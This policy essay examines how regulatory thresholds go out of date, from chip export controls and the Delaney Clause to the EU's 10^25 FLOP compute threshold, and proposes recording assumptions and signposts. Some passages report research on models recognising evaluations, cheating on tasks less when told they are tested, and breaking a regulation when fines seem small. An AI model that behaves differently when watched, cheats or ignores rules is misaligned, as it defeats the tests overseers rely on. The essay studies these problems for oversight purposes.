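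Officials closed the gap in stages. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A data centre not owned by a Chinese company could still rent its chips to Chinese customers. The House had already passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

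On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The department cited "rapid advancements in cloud computing", according to Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026). But companies were already renting out computing power on a large scale when the first chip rule appeared in 2022, so those advancements do not explain the four-year delay.

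A scandal probably had more to do with the timing. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company with ties to Nvidia, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Callander and Martin's model predicts this kind of repair after a sudden crisis. But people had expected the rule for some time, so the scandal may only have hastened it.

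In *H200*, the policy analyst James Lewis argues that the MTOPS limits failed and that limits on AI chips will fail for the same reasons. He says buyers could combine weaker chips, officials constantly had to update the threshold, and the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. GAO's audits support the first two points. The third is harder to judge, because China might have built a chip industry anyway.

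### The Delaney Clause

In 1958, Congress required approval for new food additives. The law's Delaney Clause bars regulators from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. Congress applied the same test to food colourings in 1960.

A ban on any amount was workable because chemists could then detect only fairly large traces, typically a few parts per million. In practice, the ban applied only to amounts that a laboratory could find. Later instruments could find parts per billion and even per trillion, and more animal testing identified more chemicals as carcinogens. The law became stricter although Congress had not changed it. This is policy drift in the opposite direction from a fixed minimum wage, which becomes weaker as prices rise.

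Regulators looked for ways around the Delaney clause. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to approve two dyes whose lifetime cancer risks it estimated at no more than one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks. The same year the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, pointed out that the clause could keep a newer pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers kept using older, more dangerous ones. The Environmental Protection Agency then adopted an exception for negligible risks from pesticides, but another appeals court struck it down in 1992 in *Les v. Reilly*.

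That ruling threatened pesticides already in wide use, which gave farmers and manufacturers a strong reason to seek a new law. In August 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. The change came 38 years after the original law and nine years after the Council's report.

The clause still applies to other additives and to colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food, after advocacy groups petitioned for the change. The dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in humans. The FDA said the evidence did not show a risk to people from eating the dye, but the groups were still able to make it apply the clause.

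The clause's defenders argue that estimates of tiny risks rely on uncertain extrapolation from animals, and that a flat ban protects the public from regulators who get those estimates wrong. Better detection disproved the belief that a detectable trace must be a large one, but left open how much risk people should accept from a food dye.

### The 180-day email rule

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 set out how American investigators could obtain email from the company storing it. They needed a warrant for messages stored for 180 days or less, which meant a judge had to find probable cause that the messages contained evidence of a crime. For older messages, they could use a subpoena or a court order that was easier to get, as long as they notified the user, though they could often delay the notice.

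The Stored Communications Act of 1986 took away much of an email's legal protection after 180 days in storage. Storage was expensive then, so people usually downloaded their messages, and providers did not keep copies for long. A message still on a company's computer after six months looked abandoned, or like one of the company's own business records. Storage then became cheap, and when Google launched Gmail in 2004 it offered each user a free gigabyte. People could now keep years of private correspondence online, but the 180-day rule still applied.

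A coalition of technology companies and civil liberties groups began campaigning for a change in 2010. That December, a federal appeals court decided in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age. The decision was binding in only four states, but large providers came to demand warrants nationwide. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled basis for treating older messages differently.

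The statute still had not been updated to match practice. The House voted 419 to 0 for a warrant requirement in 2016 and passed a similar bill in 2017, but neither got through the Senate. One obstacle was that civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot obtain criminal warrants and wanted another way to get email from providers. The court's decision had also removed much of the urgency, since fewer people had a reason to push for a new statute once most users had the protection in practice.

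### What three selected cases can show

These cases cannot show how often rules become outdated or how long regulators usually take to respond. They are well known because the rules caused trouble, and a threshold that officials updated on time would attract little attention. All three are also American, and the US Congress has unusual difficulty passing laws.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. Officials raised the MTOPS limit seven times while experts were telling them that the unit was wrong, so frequent updating is not enough to keep a rule sound. The email rule shows that a statute can keep wording based on an assumption that has lost nearly all its practical force.

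Rules may also change more slowly when more institutions are involved, though the evidence for this is weaker. The Commerce Department replaced the interconnect limit by itself in about a year. Replacing MTOPS took about a decade and involved foreign partners and a report to Congress. Changing the Delaney Clause and the email rule required new statutes. But the difference in speed may also be because Nvidia's A800 challenged the government's China policy suddenly and publicly, whereas clusters and cheap storage spread gradually. The remote-access rule is also evidence against the pattern, because the Commerce Department took four years to issue it even though it acted alone.

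The cases also do not show how much harm the delays did. In 1998 GAO asked government agencies whether countries of concern had illegally boosted the power of exported American computers, and the agencies offered no evidence that they had. By 2002 the Defense Department had still not completed the required studies of national security effects. Stronger evidence would come from listing every technical threshold in force on a given date and following all of them, including those nobody complained about.

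## Recording what a rule assumes and what would show it false

Unwritten assumptions are hard to test and are easily forgotten. A regulator's first task is therefore to record what each rule assumes, what evidence would show the assumption to be false, and who must act on that evidence. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for this around 1990, and most of it suits regulation.

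### Assumption-based planning

The US Army was planning up to 30 years ahead, mostly by extending current trends, when the Cold War ended and those trends became a poor guide. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed a five-step method that starts from the assumptions in an existing plan instead of from a forecast.

Planners first list the assumptions, which are the claims about the future that the organisation's plans rely on. They read the plan and the studies behind it, interview its authors and look for choices that depend on a belief about the future. An army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about future wars that makes attack the better option. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals much less, because no army would plan to train bad ones. For an AI law, officials could ask what the drafters must have believed when they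 chose compute over revenue as a measure, or release over the start of training as a trigger.

Many assumptions on the list will be trivial, so planners keep those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar calls these "load-bearing" in the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. The Army expected to fight alongside other nations' forces, but it would have operated in much the same way alone, so that assumption was not load-bearing. It also expected its long-range weapons to be effective, and this assumption was load-bearing because its plans made little sense otherwise.

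The second step is to find which of these assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them false within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. To find such events, the RAND team asked 16 analysts and Army officers to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and had to guess the Army's new role. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. People ask about changes they think possible, so the questions produced a list of plausible changes. Thirty years is far too long for an AI rule, so a more useful horizon would be the time until the next scheduled review plus the time needed to change the law.

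Planners then name signposts for each vulnerable assumption. A good signpost is unambiguous, which is hard to achieve. For example, the Army wanted to know whether the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would not settle that, and neither would three in the next four conflicts. Someone had to judge how many interventions, against how many contrary cases, would be a clear indication.

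The last two steps are to plan shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it does. The host of a picnic cannot shape the weather but can hedge by clearing a space indoors. Dewar and colleagues also describe how the oil company Shell considered building an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, assuming that gas prices would stay high. Its planners saw that better relations with the Soviet Union could bring cheap Soviet gas into Europe. Their signpost was the rise of reformers, and they named Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible leader. Shell hedged by working to cut the platform's cost.

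To decide which of these actions can wait, planners estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning they would get and how long each action takes to have an effect. They can wait for the warning if it would leave enough time for the action to work. If a regulator needs a year to replace a proxy, but a powerful small model could appear with a few weeks' notice, the regulator would have to start preparing before it saw the signpost.

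Dewar and colleagues accepted that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and suggested judging theirs by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, but a regulator can make a short list of assumptions with little effort.

### Tipping points and expiry conditions

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which they applied to Dutch water management. They define a tipping point as the conditions under which a measure no longer meets its objective. For example, a dyke might protect a town until the sea has risen by half a metre, whether that happens in 2050 or 2090. Planners work out each measure's tipping point in advance and map which other measures would still be available then.

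A regulator can do the same without predicting the pace of AI progress. It could estimate how many ordinary models a compute threshold can cover before staff run out of time to examine the dangerous ones. Raising the threshold would then help until small models became dangerous too, when the regulator would need a different measure.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes making some of these responses automatic. If specified capabilities or patterns of incidents appeared, stricter access controls, independent review or suspension would begin without a new decision. Officials would also review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the proposal. Automatic responses would prevent politicians from holding up a repair to win concessions, as they do in Callander and Martin's model, but a response triggered by a bad signpost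 could suspend a harmless system.

Zietsman (2026) goes further and argues in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that every AI governance document should state the conditions under which it expires. The idea comes from DO-330, a standard for the software tools that manufacturers use in certifying aircraft software. A tool approved for one project keeps its approval for the next if nothing has changed. If only its environment has changed, the manufacturer must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the manufacturer must requalify the affected parts. The test is whether a change alters the relationship between the tool's output and the purpose of certification.

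Zietsman would let a document expire on a date, after a specified event, or when one of its founding assumptions fails. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, illustrates the last case. Engineers can check that its neural network gives the same answers as an approved table of manoeuvres. But the table assumes perfect sensors and a cooperative pilot in the other aircraft. If either assumption is false, the safety case fails even if the network matches the table exactly. A compute threshold can likewise fail even if every developer reports its FLOP correctly.

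The analogy works well for deciding when to review a rule. A change needs attention if it affects the link between the rule's proxy and its purpose. A new distillation method that makes small models much more capable would need attention, but a new brand of chip probably would not.

It works less well for deciding what should happen next. A manufacturer can't use a tool for certification once its approval lapses, so it has a strong reason to requalify the tool quickly. But when a safety law lapses, companies escape their duties and gain from delay. A failed assumption should therefore start a compulsory review while the rule stays in force, unless the rule is doing serious harm. Zietsman's claim is close to this, since he sees an auditable trigger for human review as the main benefit of stated conditions.

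The documents Zietsman studied also differed from laws in that they were mostly standing instructions for AI agents. None of the 34 in his sample stated when it would expire. Zietsman designed the scoring scale and AI models applied it, but strict scoring is unlikely to explain why not even one document met this criterion. Some laws already do better. SB 53, for example, requires a review every year, although a date-based trigger doesn't specify what officials should look for.

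### Seven assumptions in AI governance

Current AI rules and proposals often rely on one or more of these beliefs:

- Compute tracks capability. Developers have made large recent gains from post-training and from using more computation during inference, so Xavier expects rules tied only to training scale to be incomplete.
- Risk starts at release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people.
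- A model stays fixed after release. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that an unchanged model can stop following a rule when its instructions mention a small fine.
- Tests show how a model behaves in use. Results from AISI, OpenAI and others in late 2026 show that this is often false.
- Few developers reach the frontier. The tens of models that Bertuzzi expected to pass 10^25 FLOP are weak evidence against this, because one developer can make several models and many of them trail the best.
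- A person reviews outputs. Developers now typically have one AI agent monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).
- Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag far behind. DeepSeek released R1 in this form in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, a model with similar scores in mathematics and coding.

Part of the belief that a model stays fixed is that its parameters stay the same, which stops being true when a developer updates the model or a user fine-tunes it. Zietsman notes that the FDA already plans for such changes in medical AI. Manufacturers define in advance which changes an algorithm may undergo and what level of performance would require a new submission.

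The other claim is that a model with the same parameters will keep behaving the same way. Okamoto and colleagues tested this by having twelve models choose suppliers for a simulated company. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated the requirement and mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied in only 34% of trials. Five of the twelve models still complied every time, but a regulator that tested Gemini without mentioning a fine would have greatly overestimated how reliably it complies.

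The gap between open-weight and closed models should be measured regularly, because one comparison from early 2025 is weak evidence of the gap today. The gap may also matter less than it seems. Okamoto and colleagues point out that companies building internal assistants often prefer open-weight models for their cost and for control over data, so a weaker model can still make important decisions.

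The EU began enforcement with a team of 36, which would struggle to examine dozens of frontier developers closely. The Commission could test the assumption that there are only a few such developers by counting those whose best model comes close to the leader's.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Many alternatives to compute thresholds rely on testing. If a regulator replaces compute with a measure of capability or safe behaviour, the new rule depends on the assumption that the tests are reliable.

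*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 2 December, reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

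That figure does not show how often the model then behaved differently. Anthropic came closer to measuring this by examining the model's internal activity, and found that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

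One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make it look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a test of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the previous version's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single artificial task.

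In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct aim of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. Models may therefore do badly in a test because they misunderstand its purpose.

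Since the error can go either way, a regulator can't correct for it by marking every score down. It would need to measure the gap for each model and kind of test. OpenAI has begun to track the gap, and its size would make a good signpost. But measuring it requires records of real use, which the developer holds, so a regulator would need access to those records or someone independent to check them.

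### A record for the EU presumption

At least one developer already writes down what its safety conclusions depend on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight claims behind its assessment of the risk from misaligned models, and a separate section covers ways the assessment could be wrong. One is that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. A regulator could keep a shorter record for each of its rules. One for the EU's 10^25 presumption might look like this:

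| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are about as capable as the most advanced models, and models below it mostly are not. |
| Signpost for missed models | Within one year, two models below the threshold match any of the five most capable models. |
| Signpost for excess coverage | More than half of the models above the threshold fall clearly short of those five in two successive quarters. |
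| Measurement | Quarterly capability tests, with unpublished questions, on models from both sides of the threshold. |
| Owner | A named official in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Independent experts check the results. |
| Action | Publish the finding within 30 days. Within 90 days, propose a change to the rule or give reasons for keeping it. |
| Preparation | Draft a delegated act and train staff to run the tests. |

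The numbers are only illustrative, but the Commission should set its own before it sees any results. Otherwise officials could choose a number that spares them a difficult decision. The record needs two signposts because the two errors call for different responses. The Commission should raise the threshold if it covers too many models, but if it misses powerful small ones, the Commission should designate those individually while it considers a wider change.

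Regulators could also take a shaping action by requiring developers to count some of the parent model's compute when they distil a smaller model from it. Compute would then probably follow capability more closely, but developers would have to trace the origins of their models, which could be difficult when the parent belongs to another company.

The measurement depends on another assumption from the inventory, that test results are reliable. The record should include this dependency, and the official responsible for the record should be told when the evidence about test reliability changes. Otherwise, the Commission could use an unreliable test to conclude that its threshold was sound.

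### How a record can fail

Lists of assumptions often omit the most important ones. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions in the Army's plans, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Among the examples they published, they considered only the implicit ones arguably important. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a description of Dewar's later book, unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

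Other assumptions are awkward to write down. The Army's planners took for granted that a separate army would still exist in 15 years. An AI regulator might hesitate to record that it relies on companies to report honestly, or on its own staff to understand the tests. Dewar and colleagues found that people who know the organisation are best at identifying its assumptions, while outsiders may be better at imagining how the world could change. A regulator should therefore involve both.

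A signpost is useless unless somebody monitors it, and planners may not be the right people to do so. Dewar and colleagues advise them to name a suitable organisation and make sure the monitoring is feasible. AISI has done the monitoring well. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) used interviews with 25 experts to map how oversight of AI could deteriorate. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests and reported the decline in December. But AISI is not a regulator, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Somebody with legal powers has to be responsible for responding to what AISI finds.

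People can also manipulate signposts. Dewar and colleagues had in mind an enemy who sends false messages, but a company can mislead a regulator by choosing which results to submit. An EU provider that wants to escape the systemic-risk duties benefits from low capability scores, but high scores help it attract customers, so a regulator could compare the scores a provider submits with those in its advertising. Keeping test questions unpublished makes it harder to train a model for the test, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Incident reports are harder to fake than test scores, but a company can leave incidents out, and a serious incident may come too late to be a useful warning.

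## Testing a compute threshold against the models it should catch

A compute threshold sorts models into two groups, and a regulator can check it by testing models from both. If most of the capable models are above the threshold and most of the ordinary ones are below it, training compute is a good proxy for capability. If not, the regulator needs to know whether any other threshold would sort the models better.

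### Hit rate and precision

Regulators can measure how well a threshold works by its hit rate, which is the share of models of concern that it covers, and its precision, which is the share of covered models that are of concern.

hit rate = models of concern above the threshold ÷ all models of concern

precision = models of concern above the threshold ÷ all models above the threshold

A threshold with a low hit rate misses dangerous models, and one with low precision makes companies and officials spend time on models that don't need the rule.

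Suppose testers examine all 200 models on the market and judge 20 to be of concern. The table uses invented counts to show how three thresholds would perform in two imaginary markets.

| Threshold | Models above it | Market A: of concern | Hit rate | Precision | Market B: of concern | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 150 | 20 | 100% | 13% | 18 | 90% | 12% |
| 10^25 | 60 | 19 | 95% | 32% | 12 | 60% | 20% |
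| 10^26 | 22 | 18 | 90% | 82% | 7 | 35% | 32% |

In market A, a threshold of 10^25 covers 41 ordinary models. Raising it to 10^26 excludes all but four of them and misses only one more model of concern. The regulator set the threshold too low, and recalibrating it fixes the problem.

In market B, some of the most capable models used little training compute. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses eight of the 20 models it should catch. Raising the threshold to 10^26 increases the number missed to 13, and lowering it to 10^24 increases the number of ordinary models covered from 48 to 132. No threshold works well, so compute is the wrong measure.

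A regulator that tests only the models above its threshold can calculate precision but not the hit rate, so it could easily mistake market B for market A. It has to test some models below the threshold too. In market B, 140 models are below 10^25. A random sample of 35 would contain, on average, two of the eight that the rule misses, but it has about a 9% chance of containing none. Testing the small models with the best public scores would find the misses sooner, but it wouldn't give a fair estimate of how many there are.

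Officials also need to define "of concern" without mentioning compute, or the test will be circular. The AI Act uses a relative standard, under which a model is of concern if it matches the most advanced ones. A fixed standard would specify a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. As training methods improve, these two standards can require opposite changes to the threshold.

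### What the Joint Research Centre's study recommended

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is the most detailed analysis of the EU threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend using a threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They considered 10^25 too low for this purpose because it would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and they suggested 10^26.

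Their main reason was growth. The training compute of notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. EU legislators reached their final agreement on the Act in December 2023. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that keeps its place relative to the largest models must rise after t years by a factor of

4.5^t

By December 2026 this factor is 4.5^3, or about 91 (64 if growth is fourfold a year, 125 if it is fivefold). A threshold as demanding as 10^25 was in 2023 would therefore now be about 9 × 10^26. A tenfold increase makes up for only about 18 months of growth, so a threshold of 10^26 would have been as demanding in mid-2025 as 10^25 was in 2023, and less demanding after that.

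The rate fits the largest models up to early 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that xAI's Grok-3, released 23 months later, took 4.6 × 10^26, which is about fivefold growth a year. Growth may have slowed since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can outpace this for a while by using a larger share of the chips or training for longer. Even if training compute had grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2023, the threshold would still be behind by a factor of 16.

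Erben and colleagues described two ways in which regular increases could stop working:

- Companies might keep reusing the same pre-trained models and improve them with cheap post-training. Capability would then rise with almost no increase in compute, and thresholds would be useless for catching dangerous models in advance.
- Training methods might become efficient faster than companies increase their compute. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold, which would bring in many old models.

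They thought the second was more pressing and saw no sign of the first. Evidence from later in 2025 makes the first look more serious than they expected.

### How many models are above 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues also forecast how many models would exceed the EU threshold by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates and two extrapolation methods, their uncertainty ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. A small team at the Commission could assess 25 models but not 2,007, so the forecast was of little use for deciding how many staff to hire.

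Epoch AI has counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25. It found another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. The list ends in mid-2025, so it is well out of date. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that companies announced about two models above the threshold each month in 2024. If that pace had continued, the total would be about 70 by December 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. To reach that range from 33, companies would have to release about 2 to 6.5 a month.

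These counts limit the threshold's precision, meaning the share of the models it covers that are of concern. If only the top 10 to 20 models are of concern and the threshold covers all of them, precision is between 30% and 61% with 33 models covered. With 70 models, it would be between 14% and 29%. The list of 33 includes the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2, two models from 2023 that are far behind today's best.

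The count is uncertain because few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision. It inferred several others from the models' scores on standard tests. When its researchers tried this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. In its wider database, Epoch AI warns that even its "confident" figures may be wrong by a factor of three and its speculative ones by a factor of 30. The Commission will probably get better figures, because providers have to notify it.

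### More efficient training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, such as by using better data. Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers then raised the score of a model with only 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on specially made data, using about 2% more compute. That is a large gain, but on one narrow test, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects.

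If efficient methods spread to every developer, the largest training runs still produce the best models, so compute continues to rank models correctly. If the regulator has chosen a relative standard, the threshold should rise with the frontier, but under a fixed standard it should fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same dangerous ability.

Erben and colleagues mostly favour the relative standard and would lower the threshold only as a last resort. This keeps the number of covered models manageable, but a model with an ability that was alarming in 2025 can escape the threshold in 2027 because better models exist. They expect regulators to deal with such models by other means.

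In both cases, greater efficiency mainly makes the threshold number wrong. It makes compute the wrong measure when one company has a much better method than its competitors, because that company's models will outperform others that used more compute.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is post-training that teaches a model to work through many steps before it answers. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and spending that compute on more pre-training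 would have changed the scores very little.

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, shows a similar pattern. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 and GPT-4o were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet o3 scored 149 for overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127. In August 2025, two months after the experts' work for the Joint Research Centre ended, OpenAI released GPT-5. It was the most capable model of its time, although according to Epoch AI it took less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 looks like the first failure that Erben and colleagues described, in which developers leave pre-training alone and get their gains from post-training that takes little compute.

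One of their proposals would have made this harder to see. To reduce paperwork, they suggested that developers need not track in detail any operations that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator asks. That exemption would probably have covered the reasoning training behind o1.

However, reasoning training may not keep using so little compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. If other developers do the same, models that gain capability this way will also have high FLOP counts, and the threshold will cover them again. A simple total would still be misleading, because it counts every operation equally. Two models with the same FLOP count could differ greatly in ability if one developer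 had divided its compute better between training stages.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. A rule based on the relationship between compute and capability in 2023 would therefore go out of date sooner than its drafters could have expected.

### Compute spent when the model runs

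A user can also improve a model's answers by spending more on inference, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. Training compute does not change at all. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a GovAI report, estimates that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Ord's earlier essay on the subject, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb:

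effective scale = P + 0.7 × I

P is the power of ten in the model's pre-training compute, and I is the number of times its user has multiplied inference by ten. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference has an effective scale of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. At the bottom of Ord's range, it performs like one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are well above the EU threshold, even though the model's actual training compute is well below it.

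Several things limit this effect. Performance often stops improving after inference has grown a few hundred- or thousandfold, although developers are getting better at pushing past this point. Extra inference also helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. And a company that multiplies inference by 100 can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model on the same chips. That would prevent a small model from replacing a large one in general use, but it would be less of an obstacle to somebody who wanted help with a single dangerous task.

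Large models also benefit from more inference compute. If every model used 10,000 times more of it and gained equally, the models trained with the most compute would still be the best. So inference compute undermines a relative threshold only when some models use much more of it, or gain much more from it, than others.

Ord softened his criticism of compute thresholds during 2025. The February essay warned that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach", but the October report concluded that thresholds need not be abandoned. Ansari (2026) takes a similar position in *Beyond Training*. He finds that the EU threshold and the one in Executive Order 14110 ignore inference, and considers thresholds useful for identifying models early but insufficient for governing them once people use them. In the EU, the gap mainly affects which models are covered, because the Act's code of practice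 asks developers of covered models to take inference compute into account.

Inference is becoming cheaper and more plentiful. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold. Users can therefore afford to run a small model with more inference compute each year, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

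### Distillation and other uncounted compute

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its "teacher" model and used only 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, the "student" of a teacher trained on 10^26 FLOP would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the EU threshold. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio is not a reliable guide to today's models, but developers now distil models routinely. Meta, for example, used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to train the smaller ones.

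A student is usually somewhat weaker than its teacher. If a company puts both on the market, the threshold covers the more capable model, so missing the student does limited harm. Missing the student matters more when the company keeps the teacher to itself, because the student may then be among the best models outsiders can use.

Counting more of the teacher model's compute might help, but no amount is obviously correct. Counting all of it would make a weak student model look as powerful as its teacher. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute the teacher used to generate training data for that student.

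Other techniques raise the same difficulty. Epoch AI notes that producing synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training it. The EU counts this compute and Executive Order 14110 did not, so the same model could have had two official totals. Developers also use a lot of compute on reward models, which grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and existing rules mostly leave this out. Tools such as a web browser or a program for running code make a model more useful without any training.

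Better counting rules could deal with synthetic data and reward models, but not with the tools a user later gives a model, because a FLOP count covers only the computation a developer used to make the model.

### Decentralised training

In decentralised training, several data centres or companies share work that developers usually do in one place. The model still needs the calculations wherever they take place, so the link between compute and capability is no weaker, but the calculations are harder to count. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer could split its training among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the whole run.

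Companies could also train models separately and then combine them. Suppose ten groups each train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and join them in a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its component networks for each input. The total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold would not cover the combined model. They chose this rule because ten joined models are not ten times as capable as one, and because they had seen no evidence that developers were exploiting it. If developers began to do so, the regulator could change how it adds up compute without changing the threshold or replacing compute as the measure.

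### What pretraining loss reveals

Pretraining loss offers a more direct view of what compute buys. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, then over n tokens

loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p

Before 2026, scaling laws were among the best evidence for using compute as a proxy. They describe how loss, also called log-perplexity, falls as compute grows. A lower loss means better prediction.

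In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. His paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argued that developers should use the figures to compare models and set shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the same figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

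In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures as evidence that pre-training still produces large gains. This weakens one of Ord's premises, that developers had largely exhausted the benefits of larger pre-training runs. It also makes the failure suggested by GPT-5 look less permanent, since OpenAI did not keep reusing the same base model.

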